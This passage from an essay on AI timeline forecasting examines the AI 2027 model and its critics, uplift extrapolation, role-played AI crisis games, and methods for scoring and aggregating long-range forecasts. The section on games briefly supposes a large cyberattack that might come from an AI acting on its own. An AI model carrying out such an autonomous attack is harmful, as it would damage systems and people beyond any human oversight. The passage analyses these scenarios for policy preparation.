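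He also ran the model backwards. It implied that help from AI had made AI progress about 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, while one of the forecasters, Jurkovic, had estimated 3–30%. He then drew six curves, each of which arguably fitted METR's few data points, given a plausible reason for ignoring some of them. Their predictions for the arrival of a superhuman coder ranged from within a year to never. This last objection is the most serious, because it applies to anyone who extrapolates time horizons, including people with long timelines.

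The writers' preferred version of the model started from the date when AI would score 1.5 on RE-Bench, which they took to be the level of the best humans. They had published a curve fitted to past scores, but the simulation used the forecasters' own estimates of the date. The physicist first called this a falsehood, then withdrew the word after finding the estimates in a table. Jurkovic had thought AI would most likely reach 1.5 in the second half of 2025, but the best score measured by the end of that year was 1.13.

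Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo. They paid the physicist $500 for finding mistakes and accepted that the graph they had shared did not represent their model. They also withdrew one of their arguments for superexponential growth. It relied on companies releasing models sooner after training them, which the physicist had shown would make progress look faster than it was. But they maintained that a superhuman coder by 2027 was a serious possibility. Lifland said that even without superexponential growth, the rest of the model implied a more than 10% chance of one by the end of that year.

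They also defended the use of judgement. There are no data on some of the most important factors, and Lifland thought it better to estimate them than to leave them out. He called the model the "least bad" one available and asked what its critics would use instead. The physicist answered that people should make plans that would work under many different timelines. This is sensible, but anyone deciding how much to spend on preparing for a 2027 timeline still needs some idea of how likely it is.

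Other readers disagreed about what the model was for. One felt misled because the numbers seemed to have been adjusted to match the writers' intuitions. Another said the model was only a check that the story didn't contradict known trends. If the second reader is right, the model is not separate evidence for 2027. In that case the date still deserves some weight, but only as much as the intuitions of well-informed people with good records.

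The writers changed more than they first expected to. Lifland first replied that the critique would not significantly move their overall median, then later added that it might. He had begun a revised model before the critique appeared. It allowed for uncertainty about the 10% and gave medians of 2029 and 2030, with a 25–40% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027. In August 2026 the group described disagreement over superexponential growth as one of the "huge weaknesses" of relying on time horizons.

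The AI Futures Project now prefers to extrapolate uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up coding. Kokotajlo estimates that AI doubles the speed of coding at AI companies, that the gain above normal speed doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to 20 times normal speed. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026, giving a date of spring 2028. If AI currently makes coding only 1.2 times as fast, the top of the range in a METR study, the date is about a year later. Anthropic's staff put their own uplift at four times. The result is much less sensitive to the shape of the curve, but it depends on the current uplift, which nobody has measured well.

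A reader asked how a speed-up could show that a company no longer needs its programmers. AI might make each programmer 50 times as productive and still achieve nothing without them. The group's full model includes the share of coding tasks that AI can do alone, but that share is also an estimate.

Extrapolating time horizons, uplift and revenue gave similar dates for an automated coder, and Kokotajlo took this as a reason for more confidence. He says he chose the inputs without working out what they would imply. But the same few people chose the inputs for all three methods, and the group admits that it may have unconsciously favoured its existing views. Lifland had also seen the results of a simplified uplift model before choosing his inputs. The agreement is some evidence for the dates, but much weaker evidence than if three separate groups had reached them.

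### An earlier scenario by the same forecaster

Much of the trust in *AI 2027* comes from an earlier story by Kokotajlo. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he published "What 2026 Looks Like", which described each year up to 2026. He foresaw that models would reason in steps before answering, that companies would spend $100 million on a single training run, and that the United States would restrict exports of AI chips. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the blogger Scott Alexander wrote that someone who didn't check the date could mistake the story for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history". Alexander helped write *AI 2027*, so he had a reason to praise the earlier story.

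Kokotajlo also clearly underestimated some developments in the story and overestimated others. He expected AI to match expert players of the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but Meta's Cicero was already beating most human players in late 2022. He also expected AI propaganda to become powerful enough to help split the internet into separate political territories, and has since acknowledged that it has been less effective than he feared. He predicted the technology and the industry better than how people would respond to them. The AI Digest forecasters likewise did worse on public opinion.

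This is a longer test than *AI 2027* has had, and few people in 2021 would have agreed with the predictions, so luck and easy questions explain less of the success. But Kokotajlo gave no probabilities, and nobody has graded the whole story against what other informed people expected at the time. Readers also remember the story because it did well, and have forgotten other scenarios from 2021. It is good evidence that he understood where language models were heading, but because it stops before AGI arrives, it is weaker evidence about how quickly automated coding would lead to superintelligence.

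### Role-played games

Some researchers explore scenarios by having people act them out. In Intelligence Rising, a workshop game about competition over AI, teams play governments and AI companies. Each round represents a few years. The teams decide what to research and which policies to adopt, and they can negotiate with one another. The facilitators then announce the results.

The AI Futures Project's exercise begins closer to the crisis, at about the point where AI starts to automate AI research. Each player takes a role, such as the head of the leading company, the American president, the leadership of China or the AI systems. Players say what their characters do over the next few months, and a facilitator works out what happens. The group ran about 25 of these games before publishing *AI 2027* and used them to figure out how governments and companies might behave in the story. Later games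 that unfold like the story are therefore hardly independent support for it.

RAND's exercises are narrower. Players act as senior American officials advising the president during an emergency involving advanced AI. In one, a large cyberattack is under way and nobody knows who is behind it. Players found it hard to choose a response before knowing whether the attacker was a foreign government, a criminal group or an AI acting on its own. This result is useful even if no such attack ever happens, because governments can prepare by improving their ability to trace attacks.

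The people who designed and ran Intelligence Rising reported on 43 games played over four years. In these games, races between companies or countries often made the situation unstable. Players regularly reached international agreements but struggled to make them last, and the theft of AI systems could change the course of a game. These are the designers' own observations, and no outside group has checked them against real events.

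If 30 out of 40 games ended in a dangerous race, the 75% would describe how this kind of player behaves under these rules, not how likely a real race is. If the rules let teams build transformative AI within four rounds, most games will include it, however long it takes in reality. Playing another 40 games would make the 75% more precise, but it would not correct an error in the rules. Players may also behave differently from real decision-makers because they know that nobody will die, that they have one afternoon, and that a cautious game may be dull.

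Some evidence suggests that role play can predict decisions. In a 2002 study, Kesten Green gave participants disguised descriptions of six real conflicts, such as a labour dispute. People who acted out the conflicts reached the real decision 64% of the time. Game theorists predicted it 37% of the time, and people using their unaided judgement 28%, about as often as by guessing. But these conflicts had a few known parties and a short list of possible decisions. An AI game might similarly show how officials would respond to a particular crisis, but not when the crisis would happen, because the designers choose the date in advance.

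## Judging forecasts whose outcome is not yet known

A forecast of AGI can gain or lose some credibility before AGI arrives, because the absence of AGI so far is also evidence. Suppose one forecaster gave AGI a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2025, and another gave it 5%. AGI did not arrive by then, so the first had given the actual outcome an 80% chance and the second had given it 95%. This favours the second forecaster by a ratio of 0.95 to 0.80, or about 1.2 to 1. A reader who had thought the two equally good should now think there is a 54% chance that the second is the better guide.

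Only people who were confident of an early date lose much in this way. If the first forecaster had said 90%, the ratio would be 9.5 to 1. The absence of AGI also doesn't distinguish between two people who both gave it a 5% chance of arriving by 2025, even if one expected it in 2028 and the other in 2090.

### Scoring a date while the event is pending

With a small change, the log score can be used before the event happens. Until the milestone arrives, the scorer takes the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to all dates after today. Once it arrives, the scorer uses the probability for the actual year. Medical statisticians treat patients who are still alive at the end of a trial in much the same way. The rule is still proper because it is an ordinary log score where the possible answers are each past year and "later than today".

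Take the forecaster from the first section, whose median was 2030, and the sceptic who spread his probability evenly over the fifty years from 2027. If the milestone keeps not arriving, the evidence changes like this:

| No milestone by the end of | Forecaster's remaining probability | Sceptic's remaining probability | Odds in the sceptic's favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 80% | 98% | 1.2 to 1 |
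| 2030 | 45% | 92% | 2.0 to 1 |
| 2035 | 25% | 82% | 3.3 to 1 |
| 2040 | 15% | 72% | 4.8 to 1 |
| 2050 | 5% | 52% | 10.4 to 1 |

If the milestone does not arrive, the record will not favour the sceptic by ten to one until 2050, and an earlier arrival could reverse the sceptic's lead at once. If the milestone came in 2035, to which the forecaster gave 10% and the sceptic 2%, the whole record would favour the forecaster by five to one, although the sceptic had led for eight years.

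Rankings by the CRPS, which adds up Brier scores over all dates, can reverse just as suddenly. At the end of 2030 the forecaster's score so far would be 0.67 years and the sceptic's 0.01. If the milestone then arrived in 2031, the forecaster's final score would be 1.8 and the sceptic's 12.6. Someone who had predicted that the milestone would never arrive would have a better score than either of them until it did.

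Interim rankings therefore favour whoever gave the least probability to the milestone arriving in the years so far. This isn't a flaw in the scoring rule, since the sceptic would have scored very badly if the milestone had arrived in 2027. But anyone who publishes interim scores should also show what the ranking would be if it arrived next year.

One question from the XPT, on whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by 2030 that AGI exists, is still pending. If he hasn't, the result will favour the superforecasters, who gave this 1%, over the AI experts, who gave it 9%, by less than 1.1 to 1. If he has, it will favour the experts by 9 to 1. But the experts' figure is the median of only five people, according to Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*

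### Whether short-run skill carries over

Pending forecasts reveal so little that readers usually rely on a forecaster's record on shorter questions. *False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022) explains that the evidence behind the superforecasters is narrow. They earned their reputation on questions that resolved soon, about events that the question writers had judged 10% to 90% likely. The range was deliberate, since questions that are too easy or too hard can't show who is skilled. But nobody had tested the same selection and training on rare events, and the paper argues that there are good statistical reasons to expect the benefit to shrink towards zero as events become rarer.

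The Forecasting Research Institute hoped the XPT would show whether people who forecast well in the short run hold different views about the long run. It divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and compared their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and these estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

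This result shows that accurate and inaccurate participants held similar views about the long run, so their records couldn't be used to favour either side of the argument, even if short-run skill carried over perfectly to long-run forecasts. It doesn't show that skill fails to carry over, which can't be tested until long-run outcomes are known.

The result also doesn't show that the true correlation is zero. With about 170 participants, chance alone can move a measured correlation by 0.15 in either direction. Scores based on 38 questions also contain a lot of luck. If luck made up three-quarters of the variation in scores, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and risk estimates would show up as only 0.15. The result makes it unlikely that the best forecasters were overwhelmingly on one side, but they could have leaned modestly either way.

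Averaging all the questions into a single score could also have hidden a pattern, because experts did better than superforecasters on AI and worse on climate technology. A score based only on the AI questions would be more relevant to AI risk, but it would depend on a few correlated results.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that the tournament's strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. People may feel freer to make extreme forecasts when they can't soon be proved wrong. Or the forecasters may disagree about what happens after AI becomes very powerful, which no short-run question covered. In either case, short-run questions couldn't separate believers from skeptics.

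### Forecasts that ran for 25 years

A direct test needs old long-range forecasts, but most of them can't be used. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy points out that many are too imprecise to judge, and others concern statistics nobody reliably collects any more.

Tetlock's early research is an exception. In 1988 and 1997 he asked specialists and generalists how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers, with at least one test explosion as proof, within 5, 10 and 25 years. He also asked about changes in national borders. After the last deadline passed in 2022, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the answers in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2024).

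Specialists beat generalists in the short run on nuclear weapons but not on borders, and accuracy fell faster with time on borders. A reader could apply this to AI by checking whether a group has a short-run advantage on AI questions, as the AI experts did in the XPT. That is a mild reason to give their longer forecasts more weight, though the pattern comes from only two topics.

Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that their samples were small, that their probability scale was flawed, that the forecasters had little time to think, and that they counted as an expert anyone with postgraduate training in a relevant field who saw the topic as central to their work. The results also depended on single events. The specialists' advantage grew when the researchers rescored the forecasts as if Iran had acquired nuclear weapons, and disappeared when they rescored them as if a nuclear war had happened.

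The researchers also chose topics on which long-range forecasting had a reasonable chance of success, those where 5% to 25% of cases change over 25 years. Most countries without nuclear weapons still don't have them a generation later, and a specialist can learn which few are likely to be exceptions. AI has changed far more quickly than that, and the arrival of AGI is a single event. The study is good evidence that some forecasts beyond a few years have value, but weak evidence that anyone can predict when AGI will arrive.

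### Reciprocal scoring

Another approach is to score forecasters against one another. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose a method with three steps:

1. The organizer recruits forecasters with strong records and divides them into two groups that can't communicate.
2. Each person researches the question and predicts the median forecast of the other group.
3. The organizer pays people according to how close they come, using the squared distance from that median.

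The hope is that skilled people who have to guess other skilled people's conclusions will find it easiest to work out the right answer. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* calls the most accurate answer the "Schelling point", the one people converge on when they can't coordinate.

Karger and colleagues test the argument with an example in which three people forecast how many deaths pandemics will cause in the next century and win a prize only if they all agree. They would say zero without any effort, 100 million after a quick search, and 500 million after serious modelling. Agreement on any of these answers is stable, because nobody gains by being the only one to change. But if everyone knows that at least one of the three always does the serious modelling, and expects such modelling to lead to the same number, only 500 million can win.

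They also give a more general version. Suppose a forecaster gives weight α to being right and weight π to matching the others. His best report is

(α × his estimate of the truth + π × his expectation of the others' average) / (α + π).

If everyone's information is equally good and unbiased, a forecaster's best guess about the others' forecasts is the same as his best guess about the truth. The two terms are then equal, and he reports what he believes.

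A forecaster rewarded for matching another group's forecast has a reason not to report his own estimate when he knows something the group doesn't. An employee of an AI company who has seen an unreleased model might put the chance of some milestone at 80% and expect the other group to say 40%. If he cares only about the prize, he should say 40%. Karger and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Waggoner and Chen that paying people to agree elicits only common knowledge.

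Their remedy is to use large teams that share information. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5%. This doesn't work for confidential test results, which are often what an AI insider knows. Organizers also have to guard against laziness and friends on opposite teams comparing notes.

### A test of reciprocal scoring

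In June 2021, Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on ten questions about Covid-19, the weather, share prices and oil, whose answers would be known by the end of the month. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. One group competed for prizes based on the Brier score. Another competed to make forecasts closest to those of a panel of superforecasters. The third received prizes by lottery.

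Each person gave a median and four other percentiles. The main measure used only the median, and the other used all five. Lower scores are better, and the figures are in standard deviations:

| Group | People | Median only | All five percentiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prizes by lot | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Brier score | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Reciprocal score | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

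On the main measure, reciprocal scoring did as well as scoring against the outcome. On the second measure it did slightly worse, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.03). I would put little weight on the second measure, because it adds up the squared distance of all five percentiles from the outcome, which penalizes honest wide ranges and rewards giving the same number five times. A better reason for caution is that the table shows the typical person in each group. By mean score on the main measure, the reciprocal group improved on the third group by only two-thirds as much as the Brier group did.

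The experiment also differs from the intended use because the superforecasters on the panel were competing for prizes based on what happened, so people who tried to match them were indirectly trying to predict the outcome. In a forecast of AGI, each group would be trying to match the other's forecasts.

Karger and colleagues' other study came closer to that. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen highly accurate forecasters predicted American deaths from Covid-19 and how 13 policies would change the 2020 total. The teams couldn't communicate, yet they ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 participants said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven said their forecasts had sometimes differed from their beliefs, by about 15% on average.

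The forecasts of total deaths were much too low. The median forecast was 280,000 deaths for 2020, when about 379,000 people died, and about 110,000 for 2021, when nearly 317,000 had died by the end of September. Those forecasts assumed no new policy, so they could at least be compared with actual deaths. The forecasts for each policy couldn't be checked this way, and we can't tell from the teams' agreement whether they were as far off.

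### Proxy scoring and the Bayesian truth serum

In proxy scoring, which Jens Witkowski and colleagues proposed in 2017, forecasters give their own probability for the event, as usual. The scorer then applies an ordinary scoring rule, but replaces the missing outcome with a stand-in, such as the average forecast of a skilled panel. With the Brier score, a forecaster who says p when the panel's average is y gets (p − y)².

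By the same reasoning as for an ordinary Brier score, a forecaster scored against a panel's average does best by reporting what he expects that average to be. He will report his own belief only if he thinks the panel is right on average. If the panel is right on average, proxy scores can also rank forecasters fairly, long before the event, because the gap between two people's scores equals, on average, the gap they will have once the outcome is known.

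When the panel is wrong, the ranking can put the worse forecaster first. Suppose an event has a 40% chance, but the panel says 15%. A forecaster who says 10% gets a proxy score of 0.003, while one who correctly says 40% gets 0.063, about 25 times worse. Over many such events, the first forecaster's real Brier score would average 0.33, and the second's would average 0.24, which is better.

The Bayesian truth serum, which the psychologist Dražen Prelec introduced in 2004, doesn't need a skilled panel. It asks each person for an answer and for a prediction of how many others will give each answer. An answer then earns

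ln(actual share / average predicted share),

where the average is a geometric mean. People earn more for answers that are more common than the group predicted. A separate score rewards accurate predictions of the shares.

Suppose 40 people out of 100 say yes when asked whether AGI will arrive by 2040. Those 40 predict that 35% of the group will say yes, and the other 60 predict 20%. The geometric mean of all 100 predictions is 25%, so "yes" scores ln(0.40/0.25), or 0.47. "No" is less common than predicted and scores −0.20.

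Answering honestly gives the best expected score because people's opinions are evidence about how common those opinions are. Someone who believes in AGI by 2040 can treat his own belief as evidence that others share it, so he expects more believers than a sceptic does. He should therefore expect "yes" to be more common than the group predicts on average. The proof requires a large group whose members start from the same assumptions. Karger and colleagues cite research in which the method made people more honest in online surveys.

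But an honest forecast can still be wrong. The 40 people might work at AI companies and know something the others don't, or they might all have read the same persuasive scenario, and their scores would be the same either way. Reciprocal and proxy scores have the same weakness. If every member of a panel makes the same mistake, a forecaster who shares it will score much better than one who has spotted it.

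### Who predicted the other participants best

The XPT's organizers used reciprocal scoring for the long-run questions, so they could compare how well people predicted others' forecasts with how high they thought the risks were. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that participants who predicted others' views best gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster at 1%.

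This is some evidence for the lower estimates, because people who can predict their opponents' answers have probably understood their arguments and still disagree. But the pattern could also appear if nobody knew anything about the risks. Suppose the median estimate is 1% and everyone guesses that it lies halfway between 1% and their own estimate. Someone who believes 1% predicts the median perfectly, while someone who believes 21% guesses 11%. Nobody's estimate can be 20 points below the median, because probabilities can't be negative, so nearly all the bad predictors will have high estimates.

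Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues found that the strongest believers in AI risk overestimated how much risk other participants saw. By the logic of the truth serum, anyone with an unusual opinion would naturally make this mistake, whether or not the opinion is correct.

The scores also depend on who took part. About twice as many superforecasters as experts answered the AGI question, so the typical answer was probably a superforecaster's. Hadshar reports that superforecasters' median dates for an advanced AI system became 38% less spread out during the tournament, while those of the nine AI experts became 35% more spread out. People paid to match one another have a reason to converge even if nobody has persuaded them, so the superforecasters' growing agreement doesn't necessarily mean that they knew more.

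### Answers that cannot all be right

A reader can sometimes show that a forecaster is wrong without any outcome or any other forecaster, by finding two of his answers that contradict each other. After the XPT, participants estimated the chance of "transformative AI" by 2070, which the survey defined as world economic output in some year exceeding the previous record by more than 15%. They also estimated the chance of exactly that growth by 2100, without the label. The later deadline can only make the event more likely, but all three medians went the other way:

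| Group | By 2070, as "transformative AI" | By 2100, as economic growth |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 3.8% | 3% |
| All experts | 16% | 10% |
| AI experts | 15% | 5% |

If every member of a group had been consistent, the group's medians would have been consistent too. So unless different people skipped the two questions, some people in each group must have contradicted themselves. The AI experts' medians were the furthest apart, though only 23 of them answered. Perhaps the label made them think of recent progress in AI, while the question without it made them think of economic history.

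Other answers in the same survey were hard to reconcile. About 26% of superforecasters gave AGI at least a 50% chance by 2070, but 38% agreed that it would arise within 50 years, which is only about two years later. Among experts, the figures were 36% and 61%. During the tournament, superforecasters had given a 21% chance that Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2100. A straight line between these gives about 42% by 2070, but in the later survey they gave AGI only a 13% chance by then. The 42% and 13% don't strictly conflict, because the survey's definition required cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, or an equally profound transformation.

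Tetlock and colleagues describe a test for risks that build up over time. If the chance of nuclear war is 1% each year and the years are independent, the chance of at least one war in a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63.4%. People who add up the yearly risks get 100%, and people who average them get 1%. Similarly, an AI forecaster who gives an event a 5% chance of happening within five years and a 7% chance within 25 implies that, if it doesn't happen in the first five years, it has only about a 2% chance of happening in the next twenty. The forecaster may have a reason for this, such as expecting a ban, but should be able to give it.

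A forecaster who fails a test like this has given at least one wrong answer, but the test doesn't show which. Passing is only weak evidence of accuracy, since someone who gives AGI a 0% chance by every date would also pass.

### How wording moves the date

AI Impacts' surveys of AI researchers contain the largest known conflict of this kind. In 2023 the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, by 2047, and a 50% chance of full automation of labour, meaning machines that can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, by 2116. Both questions were about what is feasible, not what companies would adopt. The dates are 69 years apart, even though it is hard to name an occupation that machines couldn't do if they could do every task.

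Different respondents answered the two questions, so the answers could differ without anyone contradicting themselves. Some respondents may have thought that certain jobs, such as a priest's, involve more than a list of tasks. Those asked about full automation also answered questions about several particular occupations first, and thinking about individual jobs, such as a surgeon's, may have made full automation seem further away. Either way, 2116 could be cited as the view of AI researchers with almost as much justification as 2047.

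The 2047 figure combines answers to two wordings of the question. Some researchers gave the probability of HLMI by fixed years, and others gave the years by which its probability would reach fixed levels. The first wording tends to produce later dates, as it did in 2016 with the question about writing a top-forty hit. AI Impacts averages the two, which is sensible when nobody knows which is better. As a result, part of the difference between two surveys can come from their wording, and a reader should check the wording before concluding that one group is more optimistic.

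Estimates of small probabilities are even more sensitive to how the question is asked. In a survey accompanying the XPT, members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as one in 10,000, than when they answered in percentages. An employee of the institute said in comments on its announcement that experts and superforecasters were probably less affected, because they had thought about the risks before or were used to probabilities. A critic replied that an effect a thousand times smaller would still change the estimates enormously. Until someone runs the same experiment on experts, there is little basis for either trusting or dismissing their very low estimates.

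### Ranges that exclude one another

In late 2024 the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked readers of his website for 30 forecasts about AI in 2027 and 2030. For many quantities, such as the share of human competitors that the best AI system would beat in a major programming contest, they gave a range that they were 90% sure would contain the answer. Carlini reports in *AI forecasting retrospective* (2025) that the ranges were so narrow and scattered that no possible answer lies inside more than half of them.

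About 10% of the ranges should miss the answer, but at least half will, so at least 40% more of these readers will be wrong than should be. This could be bad luck on one question, because well-calibrated people can all be surprised together. But if 90% of ranges contain the answer on average, half or more can miss on at most one question in five. Carlini found the same overconfidence on every question, both among people who expected AGI soon and among people who thought language models would never be useful.

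The AI Digest respondents' ranges for benchmarks were much better calibrated than those of Carlini's readers, but the respondents were forecasting only a year ahead, on tests whose recent scores they could look up. Carlini's readers forecast two to five years ahead on a wider set of questions, which is closer to forecasting AGI.

His method can show that a crowd is overconfident years before the outcomes are known, but it can't show which people in it are overconfident, because some of the narrowest ranges may turn out to be right. A wide range doesn't prove good judgement either, since any reader could have guaranteed a correct answer to the programming question by giving a range from 0 to 100%.

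## Combining forecasts

When forecasters disagree about AGI and nobody can tell who is right, a reader can combine their forecasts into one, called an aggregate. In the XPT, taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The gain depends partly on the rule for combining them, but mostly on whether the forecasters make different mistakes.

### Why an average beats its typical member

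Suppose three forecasters give a milestone chances of 1%, 10% and 50% of arriving by 2030. The mean forecast is 20.3%. If the milestone arrives, their Brier scores average 0.680, while the mean forecast scores 0.635. If it doesn't arrive, their scores average 0.087 and the mean forecast scores 0.041. The mean forecast is better by 0.045 in both cases.

This follows from an identity that Krogh and Vedelsby published in 1994 and that Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, apply to forecasting. Let pᵢ be each person's forecast, p̄ their mean, and x the outcome (0 or 1). Each person's error has two parts:

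pᵢ − x = (pᵢ − p̄) + (p̄ − x).

Now square both sides and average over the forecasters. The cross term is 2(p̄ − x) times the average of (pᵢ − p̄), which is zero because the gaps above and below a mean cancel. Rearranging what is left gives

(p̄ − x)² = average of (pᵢ − x)² − average of (pᵢ − p̄)².

The Brier score of the mean forecast equals the forecasters' average Brier score minus the variance of their forecasts. So whatever happens, the mean forecast scores better than the forecasters do on average, unless they all agree. The same holds for timeline forecasts, because the CRPS adds up Brier scores over all dates.

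The guarantee is only that the mean forecast beats the three people's average score, so individuals can still do better than the mean. If the milestone doesn't arrive, the people who said 1% and 10% both do better. The guarantee also doesn't cover the median. If the milestone arrives, the median forecast of 10% scores 0.810, which is worse than the three people's average score of 0.680.

### Mean, median or odds

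Another common rule is to take the geometric mean of the odds, which are the probability of an event divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. The three forecasts correspond to odds of 1 to 99, 1 to 9 and 1 to 1. Multiplying them and taking the cube root gives odds of about 1 to 9.6, or a probability of 9.4%. This is close to the median here, and both are less than half the arithmetic mean of the probabilities.

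The mean makes sense if one of the forecasters has the right model and the reader has no idea which. Each then has a one in three chance of being right, and the overall probability is 20.3%. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, a post on the forum LessWrong, defends the mean partly for this reason.

The median protects the aggregate from one careless answer. If the person who said 50% had said 99%, the mean would rise to 36.7% and the geometric mean of odds to 32.5%, but the median would stay at 10%. A commenter on the post gave the example of ten people estimating the chance of winning a lottery. If nine say one in 100 million and the tenth says one in ten, the mean is absurdly high, at about one in 100.

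But the tenth person may be the only one who has checked. A reply to the comment gives the example of asking ten people for their chance of catching a virus that contains a particular genetic sequence. Nine treat the sequence as random and give a tiny probability, while the tenth looks it up and finds that it belongs to the virus that causes Covid-19. The ten numbers are the same as in the lottery example, so no formula that uses only those numbers could distinguish the two cases.

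If a test result should triple every forecaster's odds, it also triples the geometric mean of those odds, so updating the forecasts and then combining them gives the same result as combining them and then updating. The mean of probabilities lacks this useful property. But a single forecast of 0% makes the geometric mean zero, whatever the other forecasts are.

Jaime Sevilla compared the rules on 899 resolved Metaculus questions in *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*. These are the Brier scores:

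| Rule | Equal weights | More weight on recent forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.138 | 0.122 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.121 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.130 | 0.116 |
| Geometric mean of odds, extremized | 0.126 | 0.111 |

Combining forecasts by their odds did best among the simple rules, but favouring recent forecasts helped more than switching from the mean to odds. Someone who gave every question a 36% chance, the share that resolved "yes", would have scored 0.230. Using any of these rules is therefore much better than using none, and the choice among them makes a smaller difference.

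### Combining whole timelines

It is better to average forecasters' probabilities that AGI will arrive by each date, and then find the median of the result, than to average their medians. A timeline gives a probability for every date, and averaging only the medians discards most of that information. Someone who gives AGI a 40% chance of ever arriving has no median date to average.

The forecaster from the first section had a median of 2030. The sceptic, who spread his probability evenly over the fifty years from 2027, had a median of 2051. The first forecaster gives the milestone a 55% chance of arriving by the end of 2030 and the sceptic gives it 8%, for an average of 31.5%. The averaged probability passes 50% in 2039. The midpoint of their medians is only a year or two later, but it does not show the 31.5% chance that the milestone arrives by the end of 2030.

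The geometric mean of odds can give contradictory timelines from the same forecasts. It gives a median of 2039 when applied to the chance of arrival by each date. When applied to each year separately, it gives probabilities that total only 43%, because any year to which a forecaster gave no probability gets zero. Rescaling them to total 100% gives a median of 2030, the same as without the sceptic's forecast. The arithmetic mean gives 2039 either way.

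*Average probabilities, not log odds* makes the same objection with three outcomes, exactly one of which must happen. Three experts each give a different outcome 50% and the other two 25%. The geometric mean of odds gives each outcome 32.5%, for a total of 97.5%. Rescaling would bring the total to 100%, but the probability of one outcome would then depend on whether anyone had asked about the others. The Metaculus results favour the geometric mean of odds for a single yes-or-no question, but the mean of probabilities is safer for a whole timeline.

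### Extremizing

An average of good forecasts is often too cautious, because each forecaster knows only some of what the group knows. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2015) illustrates this with a basket that holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone picks one at random, and two people each see it land heads once. Each should put the chance that it has two heads at two in three. If they saw the same flip, the combined forecast should also be two in three. If they saw different flips, the coin has landed heads twice, and the combined forecast should be four in five.

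Extremizing corrects for this by moving the aggregate away from 50%. The usual formula replaces a probability p with

pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ),

where a is greater than 1. This is the same as raising the odds to the power a. With an exponent of 2, an aggregate of 70% becomes 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or 84%. The same exponent turns two in three into four in five, the right answer for two separate flips.

Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, give another reason to move an average forecast closer to 0% or 100%, which doesn't depend on what information the forecasters have. If the best possible forecast is 99%, a person can be too high by at most one point but too low by fifty, so random errors pull the mean towards 50%. They don't pull the median in the same way, so it should need less correction.

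They tested this on about 80 questions from the first year of the Good Judgment Project, and chose the exponent that gave the best Brier score in each case. People who rated themselves as more expert on a question counted as experts:

| Group | Combined by | Best exponent | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Mean | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 |
| Experts | Median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 |
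| Others | Mean | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 |
| Others | Median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 |

The gains are large, and the exponents differ as the theory predicts. But Baron and colleagues chose each exponent after seeing the outcomes of the same questions, so the scores overstate what a reader could have achieved at the time. In a separate study, *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014), an aggregate with a single adjustable parameter beat several common rules on 69 geopolitical events.

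The exponent for the extremized row in the Metaculus table comes from a theoretical result by Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden, so it wasn't chosen in hindsight. It approaches 1.73 for large groups and gives the best worst-case performance if each additional forecaster adds less new information than the last. But Neyman and Roughgarden derived it for estimates of quantities, and Neyman warned Sevilla that the exponent for probabilities should be based on evidence.

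Extremizing makes a combined forecast less accurate when forecasters share the same information. Suppose everyone on a panel has read the same METR chart and correctly concludes that a milestone has a 70% chance. Raising the aggregate to 84% would worsen its expected Brier score by 0.021. Satopää and colleagues report that teams of superforecasters, who know a lot and share what they find, often needed little or no extremizing.

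The forecasters' starting points also matter. If two experts both began at 50% and moved to 25% on separate evidence, their combined forecast should be 10%. If they began at 10% and moved to 25%, it should be 50%. The usual formula, which moves the average away from 50%, would lower the forecast in both cases. *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* therefore recommends moving it away from the base rate (how often such events happen). On several public data sets, this method made the average less extreme in 18% to 73% of cases, most often when the individual forecasts fell on both sides of the base rate.

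There is no base rate for the arrival of AGI, and the evidence about it is mostly public. Applying the usual extremizing formula to a timeline would also narrow the range around the median date without moving the median, because 50% stays at 50%. With an exponent of 2, a 25% chance by 2039 would become 10%. Carlini's readers had already given ranges that were far too narrow, and extremizing their forecasts would have narrowed them further.

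### Giving some forecasters more weight

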